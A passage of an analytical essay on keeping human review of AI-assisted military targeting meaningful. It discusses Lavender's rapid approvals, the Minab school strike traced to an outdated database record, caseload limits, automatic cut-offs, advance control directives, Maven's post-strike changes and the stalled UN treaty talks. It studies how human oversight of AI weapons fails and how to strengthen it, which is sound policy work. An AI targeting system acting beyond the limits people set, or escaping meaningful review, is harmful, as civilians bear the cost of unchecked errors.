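Hill and Gerras's main example of empty approval is of the second kind. The officer who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets was working through a long list of people, few of whom can have been seconds away from launching an attack. Minab is also of the second kind, since an officer with a day to check that one site could have compared the record with a recent picture. Both cases support slowing down at least as well as they support removing people.

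Hill and Gerras would reply that a force fighting a strong enemy can't choose its pace and has no reviewers to spare when everyone is overloaded. This is persuasive for missile defence and for battles between large numbers of drones, but much less so for strikes on buildings or on people whom an army has been tracking for weeks. An intense war includes both kinds of target, so a commander could let machines fire at incoming drones and still insist on a careful check before anyone bombs a house.

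### Responsibility and the symbolic approver

Some objections to removing people do not depend on error rates. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told the same conference as Dear that taking people further out of military decisions reduces accountability and makes it easier to resort to violence. Schwarz also objects that an AI system "sees other humans as objects, necessarily", as edges and traces in its data. Someone who holds this view would object to a machine choosing whom to kill even if it never chose wrongly. The legal duty that Stewart and Hinds stress is another reason to keep people involved, because a program cannot answer to a court.

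Armies could test AI on the same requirements they set for soldiers, such as identifying targets correctly and keeping harm proportionate. Dear argues that if AI did better than soldiers, it would be unethical not to give it the authority to decide. The argument is strong for identification, because investigators can often establish later what a target was. Proportionality is harder to test, because it requires weighing expected civilian deaths against military advantage, and experienced lawyers may disagree about the right answer.

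Hill and Gerras also suggest that an AI designed to be sensitive to human risk might choose more compassionately than a person advised by AI. They cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which people judged job applicants to be less human, and less capable of complex thoughts and emotions, when told that an algorithm rather than a human analyst had selected them. If officers react to targets in the same way, AI advice could make them more callous. But hiring is very different from war, and the finding is not evidence that a machine deciding alone would choose more compassionately.

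The best reply to the moral objections against taking people out of fast decisions is that a symbolic approver protects no one. A signature after 20 seconds does not help a man whom the software listed by mistake. Supporters of human approval can answer that the signature at least identifies who is responsible, and that officers who may face an inquiry have a reason to be careful. But that is true only if the officer had the time and information to decide differently. Otherwise an inquiry would punish someone who could not have prevented the mistake, while the commander who set the pace might escape blame. Johnson similarly questions how much more human agency there is in a decision based on what software has selected and interpreted than in one the machine carries out by itself.

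Schwarz's objection still holds after this reply, but it applies to an officer who approves attacks automatically as well as to an autonomous weapon, since in neither case has anyone thought about the person under attack. Meeting the objection requires an officer who really considers the target or, when there is no time for that, strict limits that people set beforehand or a decision not to attack. The objection has little force against a gun that fires only at incoming missiles, because the target is a machine. The case for taking people out is therefore strongest when the targets are machines and a late decision is worthless, and weakest when the targets are people and the attack could wait.

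## Measures for keeping people and machines in step

When an attack could wait, a human check is worth having if the reviewer has enough time and can see evidence that might change the decision. Commanders, designers and governments can help provide both. Most of the proposed measures come from essays and policy papers, and hardly anyone has tested them in a working targeting cell.

### A limit on cases per reviewer

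The most direct remedy for overload is to limit the caseload. The imagined cell of five reviewers has 7,200 minutes of review time a day. If its commander requires 7.2 minutes per case and keeps a fifth of the time free for busy periods, the cell can take 800 cases a day. If the software recommends 5,000 cases a day, reviewing only 800 of them would let about 8 mistakes a day pass review instead of 150, under the error rates invented earlier.

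The drawback is that nobody reviews the other 4,200 recommendations, most of which are sound, so forces are not allowed to attack those targets. This matters less if the supply of aircraft and weapons already limits strikes more than review does. US forces struck an average of 342 targets a day in Iran, less than half the number this small cell could review.

A limit also gives the software's ranking more influence, because the ranking determines which 800 cases anyone sees. The cell could reserve 40 places a day for a random sample of the other cases, to check what the ranking leaves out.

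Reviewers can meet a minimum review time without reviewing anything, by leaving a case open while they do something else. A commander would learn more by adding test cases with known mistakes to the queue and lowering the caseload limit whenever reviewers catch too few. A test case could reach a weapon, so someone has to track and remove every one.

Public experiments comparing targeting cells with and without a limit are hard to find. The case for a limit rests on queueing arithmetic and on warnings such as Defense One's report that the Pentagon's push for faster AI threatens to overwhelm planners' ability to validate data.

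### Sorting decisions by what people can undo

A staff that checks every decision equally will be too slow for missile defence and too hasty when deciding whether to strike a building. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) proposes letting much of the kill chain run at machine speed and keeping deliberate delays for decisions with irreversible consequences. Talbert is a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports special operations forces. The table combines this idea with the consequences of waiting.

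| | Waiting costs little | Waiting costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| People can undo it | Moving a surveillance drone: software acts, and people check a sample | Isolating an infected laptop: software acts at once, and a technician can reconnect it |
| Nobody can undo it | Bombing a building: people take as long as the check needs | Firing at an incoming missile: software acts within limits that people set beforehand |

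Sorting actions by urgency and by how easily they can be undone takes little time, but people can sort them wrongly. CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update looked reversible, but it crashed millions of computers before the company withdrew it. An action that is easy to undo once may be practically impossible to undo a million times, so people have to consider the whole batch when they sort. Commanders under pressure may also label too many targets urgent.

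Sorting by task has a similar weakness, because a task is only as low-risk as the decisions that depend on it. Bode (2025) suggests in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that armed forces map where machines now shape decisions and set different risk thresholds. Machine influence might be acceptable in data processing, for example, but not in nominating targets. At Minab, however, the fatal error was in routine record-keeping, which most people would have classed as low-risk.

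No sorting rule settles the hardest cases, which are urgent, irreversible and dangerous to people, such as a launcher about to fire from beside a house. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) notes that under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it is wise. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or lead local people to stop helping an army. Summers wants allied governments to agree now, before they fully integrate the software, on which of these judgments people must keep making. Governments could make some of these judgments before a battle, including how much danger to the people in the house would rule out an attack.

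### Automatic cut-offs

A cut-off stops a process without waiting for anyone to understand what is wrong, so it suits errors that grow faster than people can react. The best evidence for cut-offs is the five-second pause in futures trading during the 2010 crash. Knight Capital had no cut-off, and an enforced $2 million limit might have stopped its faulty program in about a second.

Sandberg warns that such devices catch only events that someone described in advance. A limit on strikes per hour would not have saved the school in Minab, because the strike was one of hundreds that day and they came at a normal pace. A rule against attacking any building whose use nobody has confirmed within the past year would have prevented the attack, but it is much easier to see the need for that rule now than it was before the war.

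The warnings in the military's databases came close to such a rule, but Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed them. A warning does not work as a cut-off if the person in a hurry can dismiss it. It would work if it could be lifted only by someone outside the strike's chain of command, but the military would then be unable to strike many legitimate fixed targets until analysts had rechecked them.

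Designers can partly answer Sandberg's objection by stopping the process on general symptoms instead of specific events. Software might stop it when two sources disagree about a building, or when reviewers suddenly reject far fewer recommendations than usual. Such rules would catch some faults that nobody foresaw, but they would also cause more false stops. An enemy who learned the rules could trigger a stop, for instance by feeding the sensors contradictory signals just before an attack.

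### Showing data age and rival explanations

A display that shows the age of each fact can help with a different failure, in which the reviewer has time but sees only a label presented as certain. Each fact needs its own date, because a building's position may be correct after ten years while its use changed last month. The display would have to show, for example, that the position came from yesterday's picture and the description from a record nobody had confirmed since 2015. The extra dates would make the screen more crowded, and officers who see old dates on most entries may stop noticing them.

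Talbert describes a "triage trap" in which software filters out other targets before the commander sees them, leaving a single option to approve or reject. A commander with automation bias can at least see the other targets. Training people to be sceptical doesn't help much with options they never see. Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to require software to show competing explanations, other targets or its uncertainty in certain kinds of decision, even if this takes longer.

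The essay adds several smaller changes:

- The person who finds a target should not be the person who authorises the attack. US forces already work this way against targets that appear during an operation.
- The software should hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgment.
- Questioning a target should take no more clicks than approving it.
- Whoever authorises a strike should explain in one sentence why this target meets the criteria now.

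The evidence is slight. Talbert describes a training exercise in which software watched a hotel's cameras for a role-player on the opposing side. The man left by a side exit with his head down and a simple disguise, and the software moved that camera down its list. An analyst later rewound the video, only because another sensor suggested the man had left the building, and recognised him by his uneven walk. The exercise shows that ranking can hide what matters. It also shows a limit of having software offer rival explanations, since software that had not recognised the man could not have offered him as one.

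Hiding the confidence score has slightly more support, because the West Point cadets, who answered before they saw any advice, seldom switched to a wrong recommendation. But no group in that experiment saw the advice first, so it can't show that answering first made the difference.

The one-sentence explanation would probably have failed at Minab, because an officer could have sincerely written, "This is a Revolutionary Guard naval base on the approved list." It would have been better to ask when anyone had last confirmed that, since an honest answer would have revealed the problem.

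These displays also take up review time. The team in the queue example needs one minute per case, so it can check 60 an hour, and it receives 54. If reading rival explanations adds a minute to every case, capacity falls to 30 an hour and the queue grows without limit. If it adds a minute to only one case in ten, capacity falls to about 54.5 an hour, and the average time to finish a check, including the wait, rises from 10 minutes to nearly two hours. With 45 cases an hour, the same change raises the average from 4 minutes to only about 6. Better displays therefore work only if the caseload is limited.

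Talbert acknowledges that the measures need staff and time, that people under pressure will find ways around them, and that some would be useless in a defence lasting seconds.

### A supervisor above the cycle

Other proposals move people to a different point in the process. Murray and colleagues' National Defense University model starts from the current arrangement, in which people work inside the decision cycle, between machines that collect data at the start and machines that carry out orders at the end. Staff check the situation only a few times, mostly early on, so their information becomes outdated as they work. The model would place people above the cycle, where they would set the aims, limits and criteria for an attack. Machines would then observe, interpret and act within those limits, checking the situation far more often. A person would still make the final decision to use force,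 because the researchers consider it unacceptable to give up accountability for better timing.

The model was written with influence campaigns in mind, so the shootdown by USS Gettysburg is a hard test of it. Software that kept comparing the "unknown" contacts with every other source might have found the friendly track that the strike group's lawyer noticed. But more frequent checks would not have repaired the ship's faulty identification equipment, which sometimes displayed old replies, and querying it ten times as often could have made false information look better confirmed.

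The final decision would also have stayed slow. About a minute separated the two shots, and the officer overseeing the battle, who already had a role much like that of the model's supervisor, took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire. The model can keep the picture of the battle current until someone has to decide, but it does not speed up the decision. It may make the decision harder, because a person who has not worked through the evidence has to take in the machine's interpretation all at once.

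### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist S. Kate Devitt proposes an advance control directive, in which people decide before the action starts what an autonomous system may do once events move too fast for a person to follow. The idea comes from medicine, where patients can write an advance care directive stating what treatment they want if they become unable to decide.

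Commanders would do the careful thinking in advance, by working with the system in simulations, exercises and trials. Engineers would slow down a simulated cyber defence so that people could consider each decision, and speed up a simulated months-long undersea patrol so that people would not lose concentration. For a swarm, they would simulate many risky situations and show people the range of results. The commanders would then write the limits they accept into a directive, and after an incident investigators could compare what the system did with what the directive allowed.

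Devitt's method addresses both speed and boredom, but it needs good simulators and a lot of expert time. Devitt does not provide a tested directive or specify the legal limits that any particular weapon would need.

In 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, which shows how the method could fail. Patriot's classification criteria were in effect a crude advance directive, since people had written them long before the crew had one minute to decide whether to fire. The criteria were so broad that they matched a friendly jet flying home. A slowed-down simulation might have exposed this, but only if someone had thought to include a descending jet with broken identification equipment.

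That gap matters for responsibility as well as safety. Devitt holds that people are morally responsible only for consequences they could reasonably foresee, so an unforeseen case can make the directive fail and leave it unclear who is to blame. The directive could tell the system to hold fire whenever a situation differs from the simulated ones. This is sensible for a drone searching for trucks, but it could be fatal for a battery facing an unfamiliar missile.

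Directives would also need an end time and a way to cancel them. If a directive allows drones to attack launchers for six hours and a ceasefire begins after two, the drones need a recall signal that still works when the enemy is jamming radio links.

### Extended meaningful human control

Amoroso and colleagues extend "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons, to decision-support systems. They count people's approval as control only if those people can assess whether the software's picture of the situation is correct, form an informed judgment of its advice, estimate the likely effects of acting on that advice, and filter what the software provides.

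The researchers propose three ways to meet this standard. Designers should build interfaces around human limits, for example by slowing the process where the stakes are high and flagging when users are probably relying too much on the software. Armed forces should specify who is responsible at each stage, from design to use. Training should teach "reflective skepticism" about the software as well as how to operate it. These measures would slow decisions and require more training, and the chapter includes no trial of them.

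In its two main cases, nuclear warning and Israel's reported use of AI in Gaza, people need to doubt the software's own conclusion. At Minab, people had made the crucial error in a database years earlier. An officer trained to doubt Maven might have compared its label with the official record, found that they agreed, and felt reassured.

Other parts of the standard would have been more useful at Minab than scepticism about AI. An officer who had to estimate the effects of the strike would have had to find out who used the building. If someone had been responsible for getting corrections into the target database, the analyst's 2019 note might not have stayed in a separate tool.

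An armed force that applied the standard strictly to every shot would also have to give up much of its missile defence, because nobody can form an informed judgment about each shot at a missile that is seconds away. It would need an exception for such cases, and the obvious one is to let people set limits beforehand.

### What changed after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven software, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting from September 2026. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more public information to the targeting process and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before commanders authorise strikes.

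This changes the order of the checks. According to Albergotti, human reviewers usually called in computer vision only if they noticed something odd in their last look at a target. Software can now look for oddities that no reviewer has suspected, which is probably an improvement for a long list of old targets.

Suppose a list has 1,000 buildings and 100 of the records are wrong. The software flags 90 of these, along with 45 of the 900 correct records. Analysts who spend half an hour on each of the 135 flags need about 68 hours, compared with 500 hours to recheck the whole list. The ten wrong records without a flag remain dangerous, because an officer may now take the missing flag as proof that someone has checked them.

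Maven still can't correct the military's official databases. If it detects that a naval base has become a clinic, a person has to change the record, or the next staff may start from the same error. The 2019 warning got lost this way, so the most important fix may be a rule that no flag is closed until someone has updated the database.

### When a second check repeats the first one's errors

A second check helps to the extent that it fails in different cases from the first. In the earlier example, the first check lets 10 mistakes a day through. An independent second check that catches 80 percent of them would leave 2. But suppose 6 of the 10 come from old records that both checks rely on. The second check would then catch about 3 of the other 4 and miss all 6, leaving about 7.

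Checks that rely on the same evidence can repeat the same mistake, whether they are fast or slow. Even human review failed to catch the error in the school's case, though analysts revalidated it as a target several times. A program that rereads the same database adds little, but one that looks at recent pictures, business listings and the school's website could have caught the error. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a similar proposal from targeting experts, who hope that automated comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review.

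Different programs can still fail together if they depend on the same picture. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Newer models are much better, but cloud would still hide a truck from two programs that used the same image. Public information can also mislead, because an enemy could list a barracks as a school. An army that relied on it would need to resolve conflicts between sources by examining the site rather than by letting one source overrule the others.

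There is no public figure for how many errors the new Maven checks have caught or missed. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, thinks follow-up matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. He says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that armed forces can't know whether their tools help unless someone assesses the results, and that they rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm. Demand may be changing. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that Palantir now emphasises civilian protection. To judge whether its tools protect civilians, a buyer would need a record of what happened after each strike, including those nobody complained about.

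### More people, and earlier

Extra staff reduce overload, and even a small increase can have a large effect. A team that can check 60 cases an hour and receives 57 takes 20 minutes per case on average. With 10 percent more reviewers, it could check 66 an hour, and the average would fall to under 7 minutes. The extra reviewers have to be in place well before a war, because analysts can't gain the experience they need in a week.

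People may be more useful maintaining records than approving targets. If a database has 10,000 buildings and each check takes half an hour, checking every building once a year takes 5,000 hours, or roughly three full-time analysts. If 2 percent of the buildings change use each year, about 1 percent of the records would be wrong at any time, compared with about 10 percent after five years without checks. The real database is much larger and some checks take longer, but a force that buys long-range missiles at $3.5 million each might be able to afford even a hundred times as many analysts.

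The United States had begun to build such a staff. In 2022 the Pentagon launched a programme that called for mapping where civilians were in real time and analysing the risks to them before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Current and former officials told Allam that the policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, and some of those who worked on the programme may be inclined to favour it. Their view fits the evidence from Minab, since Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's findings lists staff cuts among the causes.

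Armed forces may not be able to hire enough people. Bode notes that Japan and Britain struggle with recruitment and see AI partly as a way to fill the gap. A short-staffed force can still choose where to assign the people it has.

### US rules that favour speed

US policy does more to speed up the machines than to help people keep pace. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of release, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The strategy also set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not set by law.

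The presidential memorandum of June 5 also requires deployment of new models within about a month and calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". One of its four pillars is assurance, or making sure that AI is reliable, controllable and lawful. But Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum names no office to do this and directs no money to it. In May the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in people to evaluate their models.

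Fast adoption can make people safer if a new model is much better. If it cut the error rate from 5 percent to 2.5 percent on 1,000 recommendations a day, each day of delay would leave reviewers 25 more mistakes to catch. But reviewers need time to learn where a particular model tends to fail. If this takes them two months and a new model arrives every month, they will always be checking a model whose weaknesses they don't yet know. Running the old and new models side by side for a while would give them some experience with the new one, but it would also mean more work.

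The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons does not fill this gap. Maven does not need the senior review the directive requires for such weapons, because an officer still gives the order. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions. Clearer definitions would not give that officer more time unless the new version also set conditions for decision-support systems.

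Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans on September 30, 2026, for a separate organisation for these weapons, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would become the military's twelfth combatant command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on December 2 that an internal memo had since set near-term deadlines for it. The command could set common limits and collect records of failures across the services, or it could mainly push for faster adoption.

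Witnesses made the case for stronger control to Congress on September 16, saying that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or a company that builds its software, so the hearing was not well placed to produce the missing figures on review times. One witness, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, later told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review targets and that a single design flaw can now cause outsized problems because the software combines so much of the intelligence.

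### The UN talks

International rules are further away. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. More than 100 states wanted a new law, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama pushed for negotiations on a treaty within a year. But the convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, and the talks failed on November 21 after Russia objected, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises The Guardian.

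The parties agreed instead "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attribute the weak result to opposition from both the United States and Russia. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that talks will continue until 2028.

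A binding treaty on autonomous weapons might leave out systems like Maven, so Amoroso and colleagues want one that also covers decision-support systems. They recognise that relations between the major powers make this unlikely, and propose that states write the same standard into their own military manuals in the meantime. A manual could include details that 128 governments would struggle to agree on, such as how many targets one officer may review in an hour. But the government that wrote the manual could also waive that limit at the start of a war, when the officer would need it most.
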